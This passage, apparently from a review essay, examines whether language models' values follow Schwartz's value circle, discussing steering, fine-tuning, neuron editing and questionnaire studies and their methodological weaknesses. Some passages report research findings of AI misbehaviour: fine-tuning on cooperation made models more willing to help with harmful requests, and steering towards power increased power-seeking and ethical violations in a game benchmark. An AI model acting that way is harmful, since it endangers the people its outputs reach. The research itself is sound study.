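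The models also differed in which mistakes they made. SOLAR 10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite 3.3 8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism. If models simply inherited one set of categories from human writing, their errors should be more alike.

It would be best to compare the models' errors with people's. Chetvergov and colleagues have released the annotators' labels, but they report how often the annotators agreed, not which values they confused. If people also mistake universalism for benevolence much more often than the reverse, the models' errors may reflect how people use these concepts. If people make both mistakes about equally often, the models' errors are more likely to be a weakness of the models. Either way, a test of whether models understand the circle would need texts whose wording suggests a value next to the one they express,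 such as an appeal for equal access to hospitals told through one nurse's kindness.

### When a model rates people's conversations

A circle can also appear in the ratings a model gives to many texts. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that shows people which values they express to different friends, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen participants supplied 79 chat logs, which the system divided into 5,869 conversations. Gemma 3 27B rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, from 1 (rejects it) to 5 (strongly expresses it), or gave no rating if there was no evidence.

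The researchers correlated the ratings for every pair of values across conversations. The last column of the table adjusts for differences in participants' overall ratings.

| Steps apart on the circle | Average correlation | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.19 | −0.17 |

The correlations fall at every step, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Centring didn't produce the negative ones, because the ratings for a conversation don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could score high on all ten values. The pattern also remains after the adjustment, so differences in how highly participants were rated overall don't fully explain it. In this respect it resembles the circle that psychologists found in people's momentary value states.

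People rated their own value states, whereas here a model rated the conversations. The prompt told Gemma that it was an assistant specialised in Schwartz's theory, defined the ten values and asked for all the ratings in a single reply. After giving a conversation a 5 for stimulation, Gemma might have given it a 2 for conformity to fit the theory. Overlapping definitions could also raise the correlations between neighbouring values. The highest correlation, 0.61, was between tradition and conformity, and a remark about obeying one's parents could count towards both.

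The ratings do contain some information about the participants. Using only the value ratings, a simple classifier matched conversations to the right relationship 36.8% of the time, compared with 23% by chance. Before seeing their results, participants also answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one contact than another. Excluding neutral answers, their answers matched the direction of the system's ratings 71.2% of the time, although the questions covered only the largest differences it had found. These results support the individual ratings but not the relations among them, since a rater could be right about who brings out someone's ambition and still exaggerate the conflict between ambition and kindness.

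Agreement between models doesn't settle the matter either. Koo and colleagues had 12 models rate a separate set of chats, and the resulting value profiles had an average rank correlation of 0.81. All 12 were probably trained on text about Schwartz's theory, so they could share a bias.

To find out whether the structure comes from the participants or from the model rating them, researchers could have the model rate each value in a separate request that doesn't mention the theory. They could also take the stimulation rating from the first half of each conversation and the conformity rating from the second half, so that a single remark could not affect both. If the correlations then shrank towards zero, most of the circle would have come from the model. Because the chats were private, Koo and colleagues did not ask outsiders to check the ratings, but the participants could rate a sample of their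 own conversations. A circle in those ratings would be evidence that the structure comes from the participants.

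## Steering one value and watching the others

Unlike a probe, steering can test directly whether benevolence affects what a model chooses. If those choices follow the value circle, steering towards benevolence should also strengthen universalism and weaken power. Researchers change only the activations, not the questions, so any systematic change in the answers comes from the intervention. But steering towards benevolence also makes the words and topics of benevolent writing more likely, so researchers don't know which part of the intervention matters.

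### A table of 380 effects

Abootorabi and colleagues steered models towards each of their 20 values in turn and tested them on questions about the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. Each question offered one answer that expressed the tested value and one neutral answer. For each pair, the researchers recorded how much more often the model chose the value-expressing answer than it did without steering. For example, when they steered towards benevolence and tested power, the model chose between a power-seeking answer and a neutral one. If the alternative had been a benevolent answer, a gain for benevolence would automatically have been a loss for power.

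The relation between two values is not the only thing that affects these numbers. Some directions push harder than others, which shifts a whole row of the table. Some values are easy to strengthen whatever the direction, which shifts a whole column. The researchers therefore subtract the row and column averages, multiply each remaining number by the similarity that the circle predicts for the pair, and average the results:

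score = (1/380) Σ r(A,B) · cos(18° × steps between A and B),

where r(A,B) is what remains of the effect on value B of steering towards value A. The score is high when the remainders are positive for neighbours and negative for opposites.

The row below uses invented numbers for steering towards benevolence. To keep it short, it uses the ten original values, spaced evenly around a circle at 36° intervals. Changes are in percentage points, and the column average is the tested value's average change over all steering directions. Subtracting the column averages leaves numbers that average +1, and subtracting that one point from each gives the remainders.

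| Tested value | Steps away | Change | Column average | Remainder | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 1 | +12 | +5 | +6 | 0.81 | 4.85 |
| Conformity | 1 | +9 | +4 | +4 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| Self-direction | 2 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Tradition | 2 | +6 | +4 | +1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Stimulation | 3 | +2 | +2 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| Security | 3 | +5 | +5 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
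| Hedonism | 4 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −0.81 | 1.62 |
| Power | 4 | +1 | +3 | −3 | −0.81 | 2.43 |
| Achievement | 5 | +2 | +5 | −4 | −1 | 4.00 |

The products add up to about 17, so the row scores 17/9, or 1.9. Assigning the same remainders to the values at random would give a score of zero on average.

In this example, steering towards benevolence strengthened every value, including achievement and power, whose remainders are negative only because they rose less than the others. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering towards one value "suppresses opposing ones", but they calculate their scores after the subtraction, so the scores don't show whether a value fell or just rose less than the rest. The unadjusted table would show this.

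### The same success on the target, different side effects

Four of the seven steering methods start from differences in activations, and the other three start from the model's output. The table shows how much more often each method made the model choose the target value, in percentage points.

| Method | Starts from | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Activations | 11.7 | 17.6 |
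| SAS | Activations | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| OPT | Output | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | Output | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 5.5 | 7.5 |

On Qwen, most of the methods did about equally well on the target value but differed in their effects on other values. The activation-based methods, whose directions resemble the circle, had clearly positive spillover scores, while the output-based methods scored near zero. To check that this difference was not just a matter of size, Abootorabi and colleagues averaged the remainders at each of the ten possible distances round the circle and correlated the averages with distance. A score of 1 means that the effect weakens with every step away from the target. On Qwen, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 and the output-based methods between 0.08 and 0.20.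 On Llama, the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the output-based methods below zero. The researchers take this contrast as support for their view that the output-based methods find shortcuts.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because three of the activation-based methods also steered the target value much more strongly, which might by itself explain their clearer spillover. ODESteer is the fairest comparison because it moved the target about as much as the output-based methods did, and its effects still weakened with distance. However, the lowest correlation for an activation-based method was 0.33, and with only ten distances, random effects would produce one at least that high about one time in six.

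The researchers also tested what best predicts a method's spillover score. Across the seven methods and two models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with how closely the method's directions match the circle and 0.78 with the gain on the target. On a second measure, based on the theory's groups of values, the correlation for the match with the circle was higher by 0.18. Fourteen observations are too few to distinguish 0.84 from 0.78, and they are not independent, because each method appears twice and some methods are closely related.

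The individual entries are noisy too. With only 20 test questions per value, one changed answer moves an entry by five points. The researchers used other sets of examples to check the geometry but not the spillover.

### Questionnaires, dilemmas and games

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports more kinds of steering test. Han, Lim and colleagues added directions for values to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used intrinsic directions, which came from answers without a value instruction, and prompted directions, which came from answers with one. The model then filled in the PVQ in its usual six-option form and in a second version, where it answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the steered value's score increased, averaged over ten values.

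| Test and direction | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six options, intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Six options, prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
| Own words, intrinsic | 1.03 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Own words, prompted | 1.12 | 0.80 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 0.78 |

All the directions came from English text, so they can't work only by promoting particular English words. The effect also depends heavily on the form of the answer. An increase of 1.86 on the six-point scale is 37% of the possible range, since that scale spans five points, while an increase of 1.03 on the scale from 0 to 10 is only 10%. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers tuned the layer and strength of steering on the PVQ, trying many combinations. They limited the strength so that the model lost less than five points on a test of general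 knowledge.

The main results cover only the value that the researchers steered towards, so they don't show whether the other values changed. They also don't rule out a simple alternative explanation for the six-option test results. The PVQ has no reverse-scored items, so a direction that made the model choose "like me" for every portrait would raise the target value's score too. Reporting all ten scores after each intervention would take little extra work, and it would show whether this happened and how steering affected the other values.

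The researchers' dilemmas avoid this problem by setting values against each other. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or unsteered answer expressed the target value more, and steering with either kind of direction increased that value's expression. But when a dilemma forces a choice between two values, expressing one more means expressing the other less, whether or not they are opposites on the circle.

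The best evidence of spillover in this study comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games that records how often a player seeks power or violates ethical norms. Steering towards power increased both kinds of behaviour, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. The benevolence direction therefore changed behaviour connected with power, an opposing value, in situations quite unlike a questionnaire. But this result covers only one pair of values, and a general direction from ruthless to nice behaviour would have the same effect.

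*Value Portrait* (2025) reports more pairs from steering OpenAI's GPT-4o. Steering towards power lowered universalism by 1.10 and raised achievement by 0.49. The paper lists 11 pairs, out of 45 possible pairs of ten values, that moved as Schwartz's theory predicts, and describes this pattern as what a model that properly understands values should produce. However, outside researchers cannot access GPT-4o's activations and can steer it only through its input. A model trained on text about Schwartz's theory could therefore use its knowledge of the circle to work out how someone who values power should answer, even if the circle does not shape its choices when nobody has given it a role.

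### Steering with single neurons

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce these effects. A neuron is a single unit in a language model that is active to a greater or lesser degree as the model reads each piece of text. The researchers had models answer questions in the role of someone with a given value, and again in the role of someone with the opposite outlook. They counted a neuron as favouring the value if it was active at least 3 percentage points more often in the first role, and as working against the value if it was active at least 3 points less often.

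They did this for the four higher-order groups of values. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 0.4% of the neurons qualified, most of them in the middle layers. To steer the model, the researchers amplified the neurons that favoured a group and silenced those that worked against it. A neuron active 10 percentage points more often in the first role became only 20% stronger.

A language model then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the target group of values. After steering, Llama's answers averaged 4.68 for openness to change, 4.60 for self-transcendence, 4.15 for conservation and 4.08 for self-enhancement. Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference, which is good evidence that the selected neurons affect how the model expresses values.

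Su and colleagues rated each set of answers only for the group they had steered towards, so they didn't test the circle, though they easily could have. Rating the self-transcendence answers for self-enhancement as well would show whether the opposing group declined. It would also help to know how many neurons favour one group and work against its opposite. If most did, the opposition would be part of how the model produces its answers, but if the two sets of neurons hardly overlapped, the model might treat the groups as separate. Some overlap between neighbouring groups is bound to occur simply because the researchers' list puts "enjoying life" under both openness to change and self-enhancement.

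### A model's own network of side effects

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* that the relations among a model's values differ markedly from those in theories of human values, even after training meant to align the model with people. This seems to contradict the result of the spillover experiment.

The researchers gave two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, a questionnaire on 17 values. The models answered it in 100 invented roles and with no role, each time once with each of 25 features of their activations amplified. From the resulting 2,525 sets of answers, an algorithm inferred a causal graph, a network of arrows showing which values influence which others. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to draw a graph of the same 17 values based on Schwartz's theory and common sense.

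They then tested both graphs on new roles and new questions. If a graph is right, the values it marks as affected by a change should change more often than the others. The table shows how often each kind of value changed.

| Model and intervention | Model's graph: affected | Model's graph: others | GPT-4o's graph: affected | GPT-4o's graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
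| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The graph inferred from a model's own answers predicted the side effects of steering moderately well. But in all four tests, the values that GPT-4o's graph marked as affected changed less often than the rest.

This is a reason for caution when predicting side effects from theory, but it is weak evidence against Schwartz's value circle. The reference graph used no human data, so the comparison is between two small models and GPT-4o's output. Only one of the 17 values, achievement, shares a name with one of Schwartz's. Others, such as anxiety disorder, breadth of interest and social cynicism, aren't covered by his circle. The circle also doesn't show which of two values causes a change in the other.

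Kang and colleagues count any change in a value as a success for the graph, whether the value rose or fell, while the circle mainly predicts the direction of the change. A graph could do well on their test even if power rose whenever benevolence did. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. A model's values could follow the circle on average over 380 pairs, and steering them could still have many side effects that no theory of human values would predict.

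### Spillover after fine-tuning

Steering lasts only as long as researchers keep changing the activations. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, changes the model itself and is closer to how companies shape their chatbots. It could also have wider effects, because training can alter many layers at once.

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured how strengthening or weakening one of Schwartz's ten values changes the others. They generated 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries, with actions that express or go against each of 56 narrower values, and had models judge the actions. They steered four models with examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned one of them, Qwen3-4B, to weaken the power value. They then correlated the changes in each pair of values across the test cases. They report that these correlations reproduce Schwartz's circular arrangement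 of the values.

Their figures don't support so strong a claim. They summarise the correlations in a number that mostly lies between 0.09 and 0.16. They must have left out each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, because including those ten entries would make the number at least 1. For ten values, the number is then three times the typical correlation between two different values, so that correlation is only about 0.03 to 0.05, and the values hardly moved together.

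The comparison with the circle uses a total for each value, which measures how strongly it moves with the other nine but not which ones it moves with or in which direction. Security, tradition and conformity, which are neighbours on the circle, often had high totals, but three values picked at random from the ten would be neighbours one time in 12. Chen and Shen also report that the strongest links often join distant parts of the circle. The fine-tuning results add little evidence, because ordinary training on examples barely weakened the power value. Its best result at the checkpoints they list was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on preferred and rejected answers did better, at about 0.12.

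In a larger study, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) examined 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation, caring about the user and risk-taking, rather than Schwartz's values. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured the other 23. They compared several ways of predicting the changes in those other traits, using a correlation score where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

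| Prediction based on | Correlation with side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training in other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Training on no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| How the traits correlate in people | 0.32 |
| The side effect in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

Human correlations between traits helped somewhat in predicting how training one trait would change another. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied these correlations from its knowledge of the literature, so this comparison also lacks direct human data. A trait's average change when other traits were trained was a much better predictor, which suggests that much of the change did not depend on which trait the researchers had trained.

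This general drift could easily look like a conflict between values. In Qwen3.5-9B, caring about the user fell by an average of 0.99 standardised units when the researchers trained other traits. Someone who trained the model only on power-seeking and saw caring fall by one unit might conclude that the two are opposed, as the circle predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues were therefore right to subtract the column averages, which removes this drift.

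The last row of the table is a problem for any account based on distance around a circle. The distance between benevolence and power is the same in both directions, so changing either value should have a similar side effect on the other. After fine-tuning on examples, the side effects mostly differed by direction, though the correlation between directions was 0.56 when the researchers trained the models by rewarding the trait instead. The 380 steering effects allow the same check because they include every pair in both directions.

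Some side effects were the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests (by 0.84 units on average) and more punitive (by 0.62). It also lowered agreeableness and caring about the user. The examples may have taught the models to comply with any request, a form of cooperation that people don't associate with kindness. Hunter and colleagues note that natural texts always contain signs of more than one trait, so they can't tell how much of the spillover comes from the models and how much from the examples.

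### Spillover from similar meaning

The same doubt applies to steering, because steering towards benevolence may just favour answers that resemble benevolent text. Universalist answers resemble it more than power-seeking ones do, so steering would raise universalism and lower power even if the model represented no conflict between those two values.

A small calculation shows how directly this could produce the result. Suppose a model prefers an answer the more its activation points along the direction for the value the answer expresses. Let b be the direction for benevolence and u the direction for another value, both of length 1. Adding b to the activation with strength s changes the preference for the other value by

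s (b · u) = s cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.6 for universalism and −0.4 for power, steering with a strength of 10 raises universalism by 6 and lowers power by 4. The spillover table is then just the similarity matrix multiplied by a constant. Directions that form a circle would produce circular spillover automatically, and the two findings would be one piece of evidence instead of two.

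The experiment still shows that the arrangement of the directions affects the model's choices. The later layers could have made no use of it, or used each direction separately. But responding to similarity is a weaker property than treating two aims as incompatible.

The overlapping labels in the dataset of Abootorabi and colleagues make the problem worse. If an argument is labeled as both caring and universal concern, it can be used both to create the caring direction and to test for universal concern. The model would then choose the universalist answer more often partly because the researchers had steered it with a direction built partly from the same text. Setting aside test examples separately for each value doesn't prevent this.

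Even completely separate texts would partly reflect the circle of values if ordinary conversation follows it, as Koo and colleagues' ratings of private chats suggest. In that case, any method that makes a model write more like one part of ordinary conversation will also affect the neighbouring values.

### Separating meaning from conflict

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need pairs of values for which the explanations predict different results. Values about similar subjects usually have compatible aims, but not always.

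| | Compatible aims | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|
| Similar subject | Nursing a sick friend, nursing a sick neighbour | Obeying a manager, defying a manager |
| Different subject | Protecting a forest, welcoming a refugee | Sailing into a storm for the thrill, keeping a religious fast |

Steering towards one item should strengthen the other mainly in the top row if spillover comes from similar subject matter, and mainly in the left column if it comes from compatible aims. The cell with obeying and defying is the most informative. In *BACH-V*, the cooperation probe also responded to descriptions of individualism, which suggests that models sometimes group values by subject.

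Researchers should measure similarity of meaning beforehand instead of judging it by eye. They could use embeddings of the test sentences, counts of which labels people assign together, and a table of which values models confuse. Chetvergov and colleagues have in effect already compiled that table. Researchers could then check whether distance on the circle still predicts spillover after controlling for all three measures, and compare the result with those from circles that put the values in random order.

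A defender of the semantic explanation could reply that understanding what obeying and defying mean includes knowing that they conflict. That is fair, so a second experiment should keep the meanings fixed and change only the circumstances. Suppose a nurse has an interview for a senior post on Friday, and a sick colleague needs someone to cover a shift. The shift is on Friday in one version and on Saturday in the other. The model rates from 0 to 10 how much it would want to cover the shift and, separately, how much it would want to attend the interview, so both ratings can rise.

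The two versions differ by one word, so steering that works through similarity should change the interview rating by about the same amount in both. If strengthening benevolence lowers the rating from 7 to 4 when the dates clash but only from 7 to 6.5 when they don't, the model is weighing one aim against the other. But any two aims can clash over a date, including neighbours such as helping a friend and attending a charity meeting, so the experiment would also need such pairs. According to the circle, the model should give up the opposing aim more readily than the neighbouring one.

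The comparison between methods also needs tighter controls. Researchers should adjust the strength of each method so that all of them move the target value equally, and use far more than 20 questions per value. They should also test random directions and directions for ordinary topics such as cooking, which ought to produce no circular pattern across the other values. Fine-tuning studies could follow Hunter and colleagues, who trained models on texts chosen to express no particular trait and removed test questions that also measured other traits.

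When Maio and colleagues changed students' priorities, the values a quarter of the way round the circle from the ones they changed barely moved. Looking for the same pattern in a model provides another check. If steering towards benevolence lowers power, a general contrast between nice and selfish answers could explain the result. That contrast would less easily explain the pattern expected from steering towards stimulation, which should lower tradition and security but leave benevolence and power almost unchanged.

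## Models' answers to value surveys, across prompts and cultures

Anyone can give a chatbot a questionnaire, whereas steering requires access to the model's activations. A model's questionnaire answers are also the most direct counterpart to the evidence from people, since psychologists first found the value circle in questionnaire answers. That circle comes from many respondents and a model is only one, so researchers have to make the model's answers vary. What a circle in those answers means depends largely on how they do this.

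*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* reports an early study that used written texts instead of ratings. Researchers told a 2023 version of ChatGPT to elaborate on each PVQ-RR item five times, then counted the value words in the resulting 285 texts. In the texts about each value, words for that value outnumbered words for any other. The map of the word counts matched the theory with an overall similarity of 0.92, but only 0.41 on its second dimension. Universalism had moved next to conformity and security, much as helping and obeying merged when people sorted values into piles. The study measured how well ChatGPT keeps to a subject, so it doesn't show which values ChatGPT prioritizes.

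### Three hundred answers to the same questionnaire

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, had six models rate the 57 items themselves. The models, which are now old, answered the whole questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts:

- **Plain:** rate how much each person described is like you.
- **Value anchor:** answer as a person with one named value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".
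- **Demographic:** answer as someone with a random age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- **Persona:** answer as a character the model has just invented.
- **Name:** answer as, for example, Ms. Garcia or Mr. Nguyen.

For each prompt, the researchers correlated the values across the 300 sets of answers, mapped them with MDS and aligned the map with the pooled human map from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the remaining misfit, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match). The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness to their answers.

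| Model | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The researchers repeated the whole experiment at a temperature of 0. Across both temperature settings, the misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with a value anchor. Subtracting the misfit from 1 gives the square of the correlation between the two maps, so a misfit of 0.10 means a correlation of 0.95. Nineteen values placed at random would have an average misfit of about 0.92, so GPT-4's worst map was no better than chance.

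A value anchor was not always necessary. Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with random demographic details than with an anchor, and Gemma 2 9B did almost as well with only a title and a surname. These results are more striking than the anchored ones because there are no values in the prompts. However, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the two Llama models did much worse with names than with anchors.

The poor fit of the plain prompt is not evidence that the models lack coherent values, because their answers barely varied when the prompt was the same each time. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 2 27B gave some values exactly the same score in every run, which made it impossible to compute correlations. If one person filled in the form 300 times in an afternoon, the few differences between her answers would mostly be slips, and correlating them would not produce a circle, however coherent her values were.

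### How naming one value produces a circle

To see why anchors work, Rozen and colleagues looked at how naming one value affects the scores of the others. For each anchor, they listed the scores in the order of the circle, starting from the named value, and averaged these lists over all 19 anchors. The named value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and the scores fell to a minimum on the far side of the circle before rising again. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the curve of averaged scores resembled a cosine wave.

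A curve of this shape is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose that naming the value at angle φ gives the value at angle θ a score of

a + b cos(θ − φ),

where a is the average score and b is the strength of the effect. If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, the correlation between the scores of two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

If 19 values are evenly spaced around a circle, the cosine of the angle between neighbours is 0.95, and between values nine steps apart it is −0.99. Given these cosines as similarities, multidimensional scaling (MDS) will draw an almost perfect circle.

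The circle also depends on the researchers' choice of anchors. If they had named only benevolence and power, half of the simulated people would rate the values in one pattern and the other half in the reverse pattern, so every correlation would be 1 or −1 and the map would be a line. By choosing anchors all the way round the circle, the researchers supply a population that is already spread evenly over it. The model contributes the curve, which means it can work out from one value how someone would rate the other 18.

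This could take some knowledge of people, or only the ability to tell which sentences are similar. The anchor for protecting nature mentions saving the natural environment from destruction or pollution, and the questionnaire items for that value mention nature too. A model could rate each item by how close it is in meaning to the anchor, and Pellert and colleagues' embeddings arrange the items much as people do. A good baseline would be an embedding model that scores each item's similarity to the anchor, but Rozen and colleagues don't report one. If that baseline produced a misfit of about 0.15, the chat models' results would add little to what embeddings had already shown.

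### Simulated people or the model's own values

Rozen and colleagues conclude that models may have a deeper, implicit understanding of how human values are structured. Their anchored results support this if understanding means being able to simulate a coherent person. But we can infer little about a model's own priorities from this ability, just as we can infer little about a novelist's priorities from their characters.

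A model's answers when it is given no role would be better evidence of its own values. Under this plain prompt, GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for close others 18th out of 19, whereas people on average ranked obeying rules 16th and caring first. An assistant trained to follow instructions might well rate obedience highest. But Rozen and colleagues also found that models answered items for the same value inconsistently under this prompt, so their answers hardly form a coherent system of values.

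Most of the other combinations of model and prompt gave a ranking close to the human one, often with a correlation above 0.8. This similarity could reflect a preference for respectable answers. When GPT-4 answered under different names at a temperature of 0, six values, including self-direction and tolerance, tied for first at 0.66 above its average, while the two kinds of power scored 2.60 and 2.82 below it. A respondent who approves of nearly everything except power will match the human ranking fairly well, since people also put power last. Reproducing the circle requires finer distinctions. In the same answers, obeying rules scored 0.48 above average and not upsetting others scored 0.74 below it, although the two are neighbours on the circle.

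A fairer test of a model's own values would be to survey it without assigning it a role, check whether its answers form a coherent profile, as psychologists do for individuals, and repeat this with different wordings. A model with firm values would pass this test even if its answers never varied, but it would fail a test that correlates 300 identical answers, because correlation requires variation.

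The two readings may not be entirely separate, though. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports that the internal directions for values a model expresses without being asked overlap with those for values it expresses on request. A model may therefore use some of the same mechanisms to play a benevolent person and to give benevolent advice when nobody has asked it to play a role.

### Newer models and other behaviour

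The closest repeat on newer models is *Teaching Values to Machines* by Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026). They used the older PVQ, with 40 items and ten values, and told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power. They ran each prompt 100 times. The match with the human map, scored as 1 minus the misfit, ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

An older model matched people better than the newest ones. Averaged over several ways of weighting the simulated people, Mixtral 8x7B from 2023 scored 0.87, while Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025, scored 0.82 and 0.77. No similar study of models released in 2026 seems to have appeared, but these results give little reason to expect that greater general ability alone would make the match much closer.

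The weighting mattered somewhat because many people, perhaps up to 53% according to research that Yehudai and colleagues cite, have no single dominant value. When they used a model without a value prompt to represent this group, the average match rose to 0.83, from 0.79 when all ten values were weighted equally. This supports the point that a circle in simulated answers partly reflects the population researchers choose to simulate.

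Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether the simulated values carry over to other questionnaires, covering donations, a charity game, helpfulness, personality and everyday behaviour. They correlated each value with each behaviour in the model's answers and compared the results with the same correlations in people. The average match was 0.59 when the prompt described the value in words, and about 0.42 when the prompt contained a completed values questionnaire from which the model had to infer what the person cared about.

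The second task is harder to solve by matching sentences because the prompt doesn't state the person's main value. A positive result on it is therefore better evidence of competence, but still weaker evidence than the map suggests. The tests measure what a simulated person would report doing, not what a model does when it has its own task.

### Forcing models to choose

Models can avoid hard choices on a questionnaire by rating everything highly. To prevent this, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models rank the same 140 moral statements. People sorted the statements into nine columns, from +4 for the most important principles to −4 for the least acceptable, with a fixed number in each column. The models ranked all 140 statements from first to last, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns. Each model produced ten rankings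 at each of two temperatures, for a total of 240.

The researchers extracted three shared outlooks from the human sorts and named them empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. They used each statement's scores in the three outlooks to place it in a three-dimensional human map. For each model, they built a map from the differences between its ten repeated rankings and compared that map with the human one.

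The maps barely matched. After alignment, their correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, and the correlation between the distances in the two maps ranged from −0.04 to 0.18. The researchers also compared the maps on separate arcs of the value circle. The same model could match people on some arcs and show a weak or even negative relation on others.

These low scores are weak evidence that models organise values differently from people, because the human map shows how people with different outlooks disagree, while a model's map shows how its answers vary when it repeats one task. The most stable models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, gave the same ranking every time, so they had no map. The plain questionnaire prompt has the same problem, and role prompts that give a model different outlooks would make the comparison fairer.

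A simpler comparison avoids the problem by correlating each model's average ranking with the human outlook it most resembles. The median correlation was only 0.14 and the highest 0.33. This suggests real disagreement about which statements matter most, but the human outlooks are an odd standard. Most people would endorse nearly all the statements, yet the quotas force 56 of them into the negative columns. In Zheng and colleagues' appendix, the lowest column of the largest human outlook includes the statements that unequal pay for the same work is unjust and that a just society protects civil liberties. The instructions define that column as extremely unacceptable, but the people who share this outlook almost certainly didn't find those statements unacceptable.

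The sample is also small, with only 35 participants. They came from 22 countries, but the researchers recruited them through personal networks, and 31 were under 35 years old. Leaving out any one participant usually changed the three outlooks very little, so they are stable for this group. However, the study does not test whether the 19 values follow the order in Schwartz's value circle.

### Answers that change with the wording

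Zheng and colleagues also reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1. The average rankings from different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at 0.7, whereas repeated rankings with the same wording correlated at about 0.48. The rewording test used only three runs per wording, so its figures are rough, but they suggest that much of a model's apparent ranking can depend on how researchers ask for it.

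Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for this kind of instability. They used 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the option's number instead of its text, often changed a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is the standard deviation of the differences between countries, so changing the format could shift a model's answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

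They found the same problem in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated the candidates. Their preferences changed with the number of points on the scale and with whether the model was acting as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. They changed most when the models were asked for reasons before the rating.

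The answer options offered can even create a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found a hierarchy when they made it choose between countries on a scale without a midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The forced ranking of 140 statements carries the same risk, because a model that would rate two principles equally still has to put one first.

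A model's answers can change with the prompt format without changing the circle of values. If a new format raises every rating by half a point, centring removes the change, and the correlations between values stay the same. The format changes the circle only if it affects some values differently from others. Khan and colleagues measured shifts in the answers themselves, so researchers would need to repeat the anchored questionnaire in different formats to find out whether the circle is more stable than the ratings.

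Much of the problem is a general tendency to choose one end of the scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks about personality and risk. This tendency accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

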